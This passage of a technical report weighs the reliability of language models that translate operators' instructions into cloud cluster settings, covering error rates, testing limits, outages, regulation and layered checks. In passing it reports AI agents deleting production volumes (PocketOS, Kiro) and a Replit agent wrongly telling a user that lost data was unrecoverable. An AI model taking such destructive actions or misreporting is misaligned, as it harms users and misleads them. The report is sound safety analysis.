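That is about 48 a day, or more than 17,000 a year. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 errors in 251 values. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 82 a day. Real instructions also tend to contain several values. The payment-service instruction, for example, has six parts that a model can misread. If the model read each part correctly 95.22% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole instruction right only about 75% of the time (0.9522^6).

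These numbers alone don't tell an operator how long the service will be down, since many wrong values never cause an outage. A simple formula connects the two:

```
downtime per year = instructions per year
                    × error rate
                    × share of errors that cause an outage
                    × length of an outage
```

Suppose each outage lasts ten minutes. The table shows how the result depends on the share of errors that cause an outage. The last column gives the highest error rate that would keep the service within the 52.6 minutes of downtime a year that a 99.99% target allows, if nothing else went wrong.

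| Errors that cause an outage | Downtime per year at 95.22% accuracy | Highest acceptable error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 121 days | 0.00144% |
| 1 in 100 | 29 hours | 0.144% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 hours | 1.44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 minutes | 14.4% |

The same model could therefore exceed the budget many times over or use only a third of it. The shares in the table are invented, because none of the studies of model accuracy measured how many errors would have caused an outage. The share is probably low when a model handles only soft preferences, as in the prototype, and much higher when it sets memory limits or deletes storage. Automatic checks can lower the share by stopping some wrong values before they take effect.

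A thousand instructions a day is about 42 an hour, so a model with 95.22% accuracy makes about two errors an hour. For a safety function to stay within the SIL 1 limit, no more than one in 200,000 of those errors could be dangerous.

### What a perfect score proves

A model that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero, and the length of the test determines how high that rate could be. If a model fails each of n independent trials with probability p, it gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

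```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would end without a failure.

None of the models got all 314 of the prototype's hints right. Even if one had, its error rate could still be as high as 3/314, or just under 1%. At 1,000 instructions a day, that would mean nine or ten errors daily.

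Three of the models in Marín's deadline test did get every question right with the conversational prompt, but there were only eight questions. The approximation is too rough for such a small number, so the bound has to be calculated exactly:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.312
```

A model that gets eight out of eight trials right could still be wrong as much as 31% of the time. That bound applies only to trials like those in the test, and the same three models did worse with Marín's structured prompt.

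An operator can also use the rule to work out how long a test must be. To show an error rate below 1.44%, the model must complete about 208 instructions without an error. A bound of 0.144% requires about 2,080 instructions, and 0.00144% requires about 208,000. A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to be almost 60% longer to reach the same conclusion.

Running the same instructions repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because the trials have to be independent. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for the agent's average success rate on tasks of that kind. The correct standard error was 0.073, almost three times as large. Repeating the tasks improves the estimate for those 20 but gives no information about tasks outside the test.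 Many of the prototype's 314 hints are rewordings of the same few intents, so they probably provide less information than 314 unrelated instructions.

### The limits of testing

Engineers discussed the same problem long before language models, and two papers from 1993 are still the standard statement of it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software such as an aircraft's flight controls. They began by converting the probability of failure per input, p, into the probability of at least one failure over a period of t hours, with K inputs an hour:

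```
P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(K × t)
```

By this calculation, the model with 95.22% accuracy and 42 instructions an hour has an 87% chance of producing at least one wrong value in any hour. Butler and Finelli's example was a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it processes ten inputs a second, its failure probability per input has to be below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that limit, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

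Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after testers removed the first bug to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. Extending this trend, they estimated that the program would meet the flight-control target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

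Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester can conclude from a period without failures. Starting from complete ignorance about the failure rate, they calculated the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t:

```
R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure gives only an even chance of another thousand. By the same reasoning, a perfect score on 314 hints would give about an even chance that the next 314 also contain no error. At 1,000 instructions a day, the next 314 would take seven and a half hours.

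Testers can reach a stronger conclusion if they have reasons to trust the system before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered reasons such as a proven development method, a simple design and mathematical proofs, and found that none of them was enough to show that complex software had the required reliability. Engineers have even less prior evidence for a language model, because nobody wrote its rules or can read through them to look for faults.

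A system can be very reliable, as the telephone switches were, even if no one can prove it in advance. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Whether a model could pass a long enough test

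A data centre doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight-control system. If each outage lasts ten minutes, a 99.99% availability target allows about five outages a year, or 0.0006 an hour. Butler and Finelli would call this moderate reliability, and their argument against testing concerns systems that must be thousands of times more reliable.

They also found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A system that gets one input a day in normal use, but that testers can run on a new input every tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet even the flight-control target. They considered this case of little practical use because such systems rarely control machines in real time. But a model that turns operators' sentences into settings is a similar case. The model in the Kubernetes prototype takes about a second to answer, so one copy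 could process 208,000 instructions in two and a half days, and 100 copies could process the 12.5 million needed for SIL 1 in about a day and a half.

Checking the answers is the hard part. Butler and Finelli point out that testers have to determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko wrote the correct answers to their 314 hints by hand, and nobody is likely to do that for 208,000. A program can generate any number of instructions along with the right answers, but they may not resemble what operators type, so a model could pass the long test and still misinterpret operators' instructions. The models trained in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, for example, did far worse once the questions were in more natural language.

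Several models could also answer each instruction and vote. Butler and Finelli examined this idea for conventional programs written by separate teams. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. The calculation depends on that independence, which can't be tested at such low rates. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more versions failed together than independence would predict. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely to fail on an input if another has failed on it. Language models may also fail together because they learn from much of the same text. Three models trained on text that uses "MB" loosely for mebibytes could outvote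 a fourth that interprets it correctly.

### Model updates and changing requests

Even a successful test applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault can make the program. In their view, the only way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

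A programmer who repairs a conventional scheduler changes a few lines and can usually work out which functions they affect. A new version of a language model, however, can differ in every internal value, and it can be worse at some tasks even if it is better on average, as in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison. An operator who relies on a record of 208,000 correct instructions would therefore have to start again with each new version. At 1,000 instructions a day, building that record takes about seven months of live operation, and developers often release a new model sooner than that.

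An operator might argue that the earlier versions count as evidence for the next one. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this as well. If all n earlier products of a development method met the target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next product will meet it is:

```
(n + 1) / (n + 2)
```

After five successful versions, the sixth would have a 6 in 7 chance of success, or about 86%. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes the new version resembles the earlier ones in every way that matters.

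Operators can avoid the problem for a while by staying with one version, which is easiest with an open model that runs on their own machines. But they can't keep the instructions the same. A test predicts reliability only if each kind of input is about as common in the test as in real use, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. New services bring new names and units, and new staff bring new ways of phrasing requests. People who find that a model handles simple instructions well may also start giving it harder ones, so its error rate could rise even though the model hasn't changed.

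### How people and conventional automation compare

Nobody has shown by testing that human operators meet these targets either, so the fair comparison for a company is between how reliable the service is with a model and how reliable it is with the people and programs the model would replace.

People also get single values wrong. On 28 February 2017, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an engineer was investigating why the billing system of S3, Amazon's storage service, was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m. the engineer followed an established procedure and entered a command to remove a few servers, but one of the inputs was wrong and the command removed many more than intended. Some of these servers ran the index that records where every stored object is. AWS had to restart the index completely, which it had not done in its larger regions for years, and S3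 did not work normally again until 1:54 p.m. Those 4 hours and 17 minutes are almost five years' worth of downtime at 99.99% availability. Other services that store data in S3 also failed, and AWS could not update its status page for two hours because the page depended on S3 too.

The engineer was authorized to make the change and was using the right procedure, so the mistake is more like the misreadings in the payment-service table than the deletions by Kiro or the agent at PocketOS. AWS put much of the blame on the tool, which let the engineer remove too much capacity too quickly. AWS has since limited how fast the tool can remove capacity and how much it can remove.

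Conventional automation can cause even longer outages. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a fault in the programs that maintain the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program draws up plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. On the night of 19 October 2025, the following happened:

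1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second copy put a much newer plan into effect and began to delete old plans.
3. The first copy, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and left DynamoDB without any addresses.

The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers repaired it by hand. DynamoDB was unreachable for many customers for almost three hours. The whole event lasted 14 and a half hours because the system that starts new virtual machines depended on DynamoDB and became overloaded during recovery. Amazon's Kubernetes service had trouble starting containers until the afternoon.

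Each program did what its code specified, and no language model was involved. The fault was that a program acted on the result of an earlier check after that result had stopped being true. An agent that reads the clock once and then works for an hour could make the same mistake.

We can't calculate an error rate for people or conventional programs from these two outages. AWS publishes such summaries only for events that broadly and significantly affect customers, and it doesn't say how many commands and updates went well between the outages. That number must be very large, since DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of address records that the automation updates frequently.

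HEART, a method for estimating human error that Williams published in 1986, is widely used in the nuclear industry and gives a typical error probability for each type of task. The probability is 0.3% for moving a system to a new state by following a procedure with some checking, and 9% for a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention. At those rates, a person would make 3 or 90 errors in 1,000 instructions, compared with 48 for the model. The figures are based partly on expert judgement and come from industrial plants, so they can't show whether people or models are better at running a cluster. But they suggest that a model with 95% accuracy would be much worse than a careful operator and could be better than a hurried one.

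Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery. If human surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable robot could still reduce the risk. The argument applies to models too, as long as the amount of work stays the same. But a company that can make changes by typing a sentence will probably make more of them, so the number of errors can rise even if the error rate falls.

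Repairing a language model also differs from repairing conventional software. AWS could add a rule to its tool to stop the same wrong input from causing the same outage. It also switched off the DynamoDB automation worldwide until it had fixed the fault. A company whose model misreads an instruction can change the prompt or retrain the model, but neither guarantees that it won't make the same mistake again.

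### Official guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers computers that control physical equipment, such as dams, traffic lights and industrial plants. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, meaning decisions about physical safety, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

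The agencies don't reject language models altogether. They expect them mostly in the business networks of an infrastructure company, where a model might analyse data exported from the plant. For AI that does affect the equipment, they recommend that operators:

- first consider whether an established technology would do the job
- test the system away from production
- limit active control without a human in the loop
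- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control

They leave the thresholds to the operator. The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

The guidance would not normally cover a scheduler that places web services on machines. Under the definition CISA uses, operational technology interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do. A data centre's cooling, fire protection and door locks meet this definition, so the guidance would cover a model that controlled the cooling even if it did not cover one that placed jobs in the same building. The distinction is less clear if the cluster runs control software for a power station or a water plant, because a scheduling error could then stop the software that operates the pumps. A cautious operator would follow the guidance in that case.

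### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if their developers intend them as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Such infrastructure includes cloud computing and data-centre services, so a large cloud provider's scheduler is clearly part of it. Whether the scheduler is high-risk under this rule therefore depends on whether it is a safety component.

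A cluster scheduler probably isn't a safety component under the Act. The Act's introductory recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or the health and safety of people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A scheduler is nearly the opposite, because the cluster can't work without it and it isn't there to protect anybody.

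A lawyer could argue for a wider reading, because the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, and a scheduler that stops a hospital's systems might do that. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the question will stay open until a court or regulator decides it.

If a scheduler did count as high-risk, its provider would have to design it for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, state its accuracy in the instructions for use, and make human oversight possible. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum failure rate, so a provider could not look up whether 95.22% is enough.

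These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to AI systems that are part of products with their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and lifts, from 2 August 2028.

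## Which misreadings can automatic checks catch?

A model that gets 48 values wrong a day could be acceptable if other software caught nearly all of the errors before they took effect. Conventional software can reject settings that are malformed, out of range, impossible to satisfy or in conflict with another change. But it can't tell that a reasonable setting is wrong unless it has a separate record of what the operator wanted.

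### The case for using models only as translators

In the most cautious design that lets a model write settings, the model proposes them, and conventional software decides which to accept and applies those. Engineers can defend this design on several grounds.

The model can propose only what the settings format can express. If the format has fields only for a service, number of copies, amount of memory and period of time, the model cannot request a deletion. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, could send any command its token allowed, including one that deleted a volume.

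The design also gives each part the work it does best. Models recognise far more wordings than a keyword program, while ordinary code adds times and multiplies memory sizes without errors. Deterministic checks, which are conventional code that always returns the same result for the same proposed action, stay the same when the company switches to a new model. After an incident, engineers can add a rule that blocks the same wrong value every time.

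Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that better models would still need such software. A model can reason only from the information the system gives it, and a cloud provider's error message often doesn't show whether a command failed because of outdated information, a hidden dependency or a full quota.

The price is flexibility. A translator can't repair an unfamiliar fault unless somebody has already included the repair in the format.

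### The stages of a checked change

Suppose a model turns the payment-service instruction into these settings:

```
service:          payment
minimum_copies:   12
memory_per_copy:  512Mi
start:            2027-03-14T01:30-05:00
end:              2027-03-14T03:00-04:00
```

Everything is right except the end time, which should be 04:00 because New York's clocks go forward that night. The table lists the checks a company could apply, in order.

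| Stage | What it catches | What passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format check | Missing fields, words in place of numbers | Any well-formed wrong value, such as 10 copies |
| Ranges and policies | "512m" of memory, an end before the start, a service the operator may not change | Ordinary wrong values, such as "512M" |
| Constraint solver | Requirements that no cluster can meet together | Wrong requirements that a cluster can meet |
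| Simulation or dry run | Commands that the cluster would reject | Wrong changes that work as written |
| Read-back to the operator | Differences that the operator notices | Differences that the operator overlooks |
| Gradual rollout | Faults that appear quickly | Faults that appear weeks later |
| Rollback | Damage that monitoring detects and software can reverse | Undetected or irreversible damage |

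The wrong end time passes the first four stages because it is a valid time, it falls after the start, the cluster can meet it and the software can carry it out. Only a comparison with what the operator meant exposes the error, and the read-back is the first stage that includes one.

### Format checks, ranges and permissions

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can produce valid JSON when they extract information from a source. The best score for correct values was much lower, at 83.0% for text and 23.7% for audio recordings. The benchmark doesn't test cluster settings in particular, but the low audio score is a reason for extra care when an operator dictates instructions.

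A strict format can even hide errors. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites a study by Ray which found that strict formats could raise the share of outputs that were valid but wrong. One likely reason is that a model that has to fill in a field will enter some value, right or wrong, as when models entered 1.0 for "high memory" in the Kubernetes prototype.

Format checks also reject some faithful answers. In an example from *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a model turned the building name 888 7th Avenue into an identifier that matched the name but broke a rule that identifiers must begin with a letter. The same study notes that constrained decoding can't enforce checks that compare one field with another, so separate code has to run them after the model has finished. One such check is that the end comes after the start.

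Range rules catch extreme values, such as "512m" of memory. A company could also reject any protection period shorter than an hour. That would stop the 03:00 error, where the period lasts only 30 minutes, but it would also block every operator who intended a 30-minute period.

The software should also enforce permission limits at this stage. It can compare each proposed change with a list of the services and actions the task requires, regardless of which access tokens are on the machine. Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a system that gives each agent or operator a view of the cloud containing only the resources it may see. CloudWeaver checks every command against that view before the cloud provider receives it.

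CloudWeaver also looks for conflicts with other people's changes. In one example from Li and colleagues, Agent A wants to delete a virtual machine permanently, while Agent B wants to delete and rebuild it. Each command is valid by itself, but without coordination, Agent A may keep retrying until it deletes the rebuilt machine, or Agent B may rebuild a machine that should have stayed deleted. CloudWeaver locks the affected resources, reserves any limited capacity, and checks the command again just before sending it. This second check guards against the kind of error that took DynamoDB offline, where a program relied on an outdated check. Li and colleagues have only preliminary results, from one workload on Microsoft's cloud.

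The wrong end time would pass here as well, because it doesn't conflict with anyone else's change.

### Solver-backed translation

Colombi and colleagues built their 2025 platform around a solver, for companies that run services on several Kubernetes clusters. A request goes through five steps:

1. The model reads the request, asks the operator for missing details and writes the requirements as JSON.
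2. A syntax checker returns any error to the model, and alerts the operator after a set number of failed attempts.
3. A converter turns the JSON into answer set programming (ASP), a language in which programmers describe what a valid solution looks like and leave the search to a solver.
4. The solver, Clingo, lists every way of assigning the services to clusters that satisfies all the rules.
5. Once the platform has an assignment, Kubernetes chooses the machines within each cluster.

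Choosing the best assignment from the list is left for future work. A simplified version of the rules, for processor cores only, could look like this:

```
1 { match(S, C) : cluster(C, _) } 1 :- service(S, _).
:- cluster(C, Free),
   #sum { Cpu, S : match(S, C), service(S, Cpu) } > Free.
```

The first rule assigns each service S to exactly one cluster C. The second forbids any assignment in which the services on a cluster together need more cores than the cluster has free. The solver does the arithmetic, and the same rules and data always give the same set of solutions.

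The largest case that Colombi and colleagues tested, with four services and 30 clusters, has up to 30⁴ = 810,000 possible assignments. They found the solver fast enough for practical use, especially compared with the models. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took about 3 seconds on average, while the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 took 87.5 seconds and produced valid JSON in only 72% of cases after three attempts.

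They tested the platform's two halves separately, using randomly generated services for the solver. The results therefore don't show how often the whole platform would put a service where its operator wanted it.

A solver is good at detecting contradictions. If an operator asks for all copies on one machine and also for copies in every zone, both as hard constraints, the solver reports that no solution exists. In this situation, the Kubernetes prototype compromised without reporting the conflict.

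However, a solver can never catch a misreading that only loosens a satisfiable requirement. If the model writes 4 free cores where the operator wanted 40, every correct placement is still valid, but some wrong ones become valid too. The early end time is this kind of error, because a cluster that can run 12 copies until 04:00 can also run them until 03:00.

### Dry runs and simulations

In a Kubernetes dry run, the server processes a command and returns the result without saving the change. This catches commands the cluster would reject, such as one that refers to a nonexistent setting.

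A simulation can also predict how the system will behave afterwards. Cruzes expects operators to test agents' actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the infrastructure. A twin of the payment service would show 12 copies from 01:30 to 03:00, as the settings require. The test would fail only if somebody who knew the correct end time added a condition such as "12 copies at 03:30".

If the twin included realistic traffic, it might show an overload after 03:00. But operators often ask for extra copies because they expect something unusual, such as a sale, which past traffic doesn't predict.

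### Reading the settings back to the operator

A read-back gives the operator a chance to compare the settings with the original intention. For the payment service, it might be:

> Payment service: at least 12 copies from 01:30 to 03:00 on Sunday 14 March 2027, New York time.

An operator who asked for 90 minutes could easily make the same mistake as the model and approve this, because 01:30 to 03:00 looks like 90 minutes. A better read-back would add "duration: 30 minutes", which plainly contradicts the request.

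Conventional code should write the read-back and calculate the duration from the two timestamps. If the model wrote the read-back, it might copy "for 90 minutes" from the operator's sentence, and the operator would approve incorrect settings because the description matched the request.

Changing the format can prevent this error. If the model enters a start time and a duration, and a correctly written program calculates the end time, nobody has to notice that the clocks change. The model could still write 9 minutes instead of 90, but the operator would spot that mistake more easily.

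Even a clear read-back only helps if the operator pays attention. If the model gets 95.22% of values right and each instruction contains one value, about 20 of every 21 read-backs will be correct. An operator who has approved hundreds of them may stop reading them. A company can reduce the number of read-backs by asking for confirmation only when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

People can also review a type of instruction once and then reuse it. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google platform that works this way for a different purpose, generating business data to test AI agents. A model proposes types of business event, such as a menu change in a coffee shop, and asks about details the user left open. The user edits and approves the types before a compiler turns them into programs, and the simulation can then use each type many times. For a cluster,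 engineers could approve "keep at least N copies of a service for a given time" once, including how it handles clock changes. An operator would then have to check only the number, the service and the times.

### A second model as reviewer

A company could replace the person with a second model that compares the settings with the sentence. The second model doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistake as the first. If both add 90 minutes to 01:30 without accounting for the clock change, the second will approve 03:00.

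*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a leaderboard comparison in which two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The questions were largely multiple-choice, which makes agreement more likely. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

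Song also tested reviewers directly, with 150 errors planted in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written all the samples. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models.

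The experiment has other weaknesses. The records of the same-model reviews don't include the raw output, and Song excluded one set because its origin was uncertain. The planted errors were not misread settings. Still, even the better pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so a second model can only supplement the other checks.

### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, software applies a change to one copy or one cluster, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If the memory limit is "512m", the first new copy fails and the old ones keep serving customers. "512M" and "at most 12" would probably pass, because neither causes trouble straight away. The wrong end time takes effect only once, at 03:00, long after the rollout has finished.

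The rollout also depends on what the software monitors. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, point out that a system can carry out an accepted instruction wrongly and still look healthy. For example, it may apply only part of a change or switch to a fallback mode that relaxes its security rules. They propose giving each service a profile listing what software must check, record and be able to recover. The payment service's profile could include a test of whether 12 copies are running at a given time, but somebody would again have to supply the right time.

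### STRATUS and rollback

Rollback limits how long a wrong change lasts. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of several agents that repairs cloud services and undoes repairs that make things worse. It measures the state of the system with a severity score:

```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service agreements
           + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

Each w is a positive weight. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. For each attempted repair, STRATUS does the following:

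1. It records the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again and keeps the changes if the score has not risen.
4. Otherwise, it reverses the commands, starting with the last, and may try another repair.

STRATUS limits what its agents are permitted to do. The agents that detect and diagnose faults have read-only access, and only one agent at a time can make changes. STRATUS blocks some commands outright, including the deletion of a namespace (a named group of Kubernetes resources). It makes others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that wait for typed input. Without such limits, 10.5% of the commands issued with GPT-4o would have made the system hang.

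Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting level, provided that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. The guarantee holds before and after each attempt, but severity can still rise during one. In one of their examples, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and customers would experience that higher severity until the undo brings it back to 15.

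They tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on repair problems from two benchmarks, and also ran versions without some of its features.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| No retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, an agent solved nine problems with the ability to undo its actions and three without it. The best competing agent solved six. A failed repair often left the system worse off, which made the next attempt harder.

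On ITBench, STRATUS solved the same number of problems with and without undo. In eight problems, the fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected Pods, because the program that injected the fault no longer recognised them. A real configuration error would normally survive a restart, so these results are weak evidence about the value of undo. Both sets of problems are also small. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might choose the right repair sooner and need undo less often.

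STRATUS also shows why monitoring should test what customers experience. In one problem, a service was running the wrong program. Every Pod looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS detected the failures, corrected the configuration and sent another 120 requests, all of which succeeded.

Rollback would come too late for the payment service. The wrong end time triggers no alert when it enters the system, so the software keeps it. If customers have trouble at 03:20, rollback would restore the settings from before the instruction, but those settings did not guarantee 12 copies either.

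There is little evidence from live systems for any of these methods. Balasubramanian reviewed studies of cloud reliability and found that only 15.8% of the 1,003 whose setting he could determine used production data or a production system. He lists dependable operation by agents as one of the main gaps.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Operators have long known that a command can easily do permanent damage. Weber, Wada and colleagues warned in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (2012) that a few wrong calls could delete a disk volume in production, 14 years before this happened at PocketOS.

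*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions by what can happen afterwards:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Software can restore the earlier state completely | Clearing a draft text field |
| Compensatable | The effect remains, but a second action can offset it | Sending a correction after a wrong notification |
| Irreversible | Nothing can restore the earlier state | Completing a financial settlement |

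Some actions can be undone only if software saves the necessary information first. After a program deletes a database, for example, the information needed to rebuild it is gone. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore gives tools one part that saves what an undo would need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. For a database, the first part copies the structure and all the rows. Payments and emails to outsiders have no third part, so CoAgent holds them back until every agent earlier in its order has finished its work.

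Even a successful undo can do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of restoring an old copy of a file, which can erase a colleague's later work. It sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility and, by default, asks for approval before those in the three highest classes. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing online services, the standard commands include no irreversible actions. But each takes effect immediately, so other programs can react to a change before the software reverses it.

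*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require a policy to explicitly authorise any action whose effects cannot be offset. It also acknowledges that the gap between its design and what current production software can do is largest for rollback.

A model shouldn't decide which actions are reversible. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) reports that an agent on the coding platform Replit wrongly told a user that lost data couldn't be restored. A user who believed it might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

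The payment service also has irreversible effects. Software can't win back a customer who failed to pay at 03:20 and went elsewhere, even if it restores the number of copies within minutes.

### How many errors reach the system

A simple formula gives the number of misreadings that get past all the checks:

```
errors that reach the system = N × p × (1 − d)
```

N is the number of instructions, p is the share the model misreads, and d is the share of those misreadings that the checks catch. If N is 1,000 a day and p is 0.0478, the model misreads about 48 instructions a day.

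| Share caught (d) | Errors per day | Errors per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 48 | 17,400 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 1,740 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 0.048 | 17 |

If the checks catch 99% of errors (d = 0.99), about one error gets through every two days. An availability target of 99.99% allows about five ten-minute outages a year. The service could meet that target only if no more than one in 33 of the remaining errors caused an outage and nothing else caused downtime. If every remaining error caused an outage, the checks would have to catch 99.97% of errors.

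Adding stages raises d only if they catch different errors. If three stages each caught 90% of errors independently, only 0.1% would get past all three. But a format check, a range rule, a solver and a dry run all examine the same settings, and none of them compares those settings with the operator's sentence. They will all pass a wrong value that looks ordinary, as would a fifth check of the same kind. If 5% of a model's misreadings produce such values, d can't exceed 0.95 without a stage that compares the settings with the operator's intention.

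Stricter checks also reject more correct settings. If they rejected 1% of the 952 correct instructions, operators would face nine or ten false alarms every day and might start to override the checks.

None of the studies described here measured d for operators' instructions. A company could estimate it by planting errors in correct settings, as Song did with code, and counting how many the checks catch. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own, because a test full of missing fields and absurd values would make the checks look much better than they are.

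### Does complete checking defeat the purpose?

Critics of this design can object that complete checks would make the model unnecessary. The software can reject 03:00 only if an engineer has encoded that the protection should last 90 minutes and that the clocks change, and by then the engineer has already written most of the configuration. More generally, a check that rejected every misreading of an instruction would have to contain the instruction's exact meaning, which is what the model was supposed to produce.

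People can write a check once and use it thousands of times. For example, the rule that the end time must equal the start time plus the duration, measured in UTC, works for every service and date. Partial checks also help. If the operator types both "for 90 minutes" and "until 04:00", which takes only a few more seconds, ordinary code can compare the two.

This reply works well for routine requests, but those need a model least. A web form with fields for the service, the number of copies, the memory, the start and the duration would collect the same information with no risk of misreading, although people could still mistype it. Colombi and colleagues object that forms and templates limit what operators can request. That is true, and it makes models most attractive for unusual requests, but nobody has written checks for those.

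An operator can combine the two methods by having a model turn a loosely worded request into a draft form, then entering or confirming the few values that would do the most damage if they were wrong. The operator would still have to specify those values exactly, but wouldn't have to find the right form or fill in the rest.
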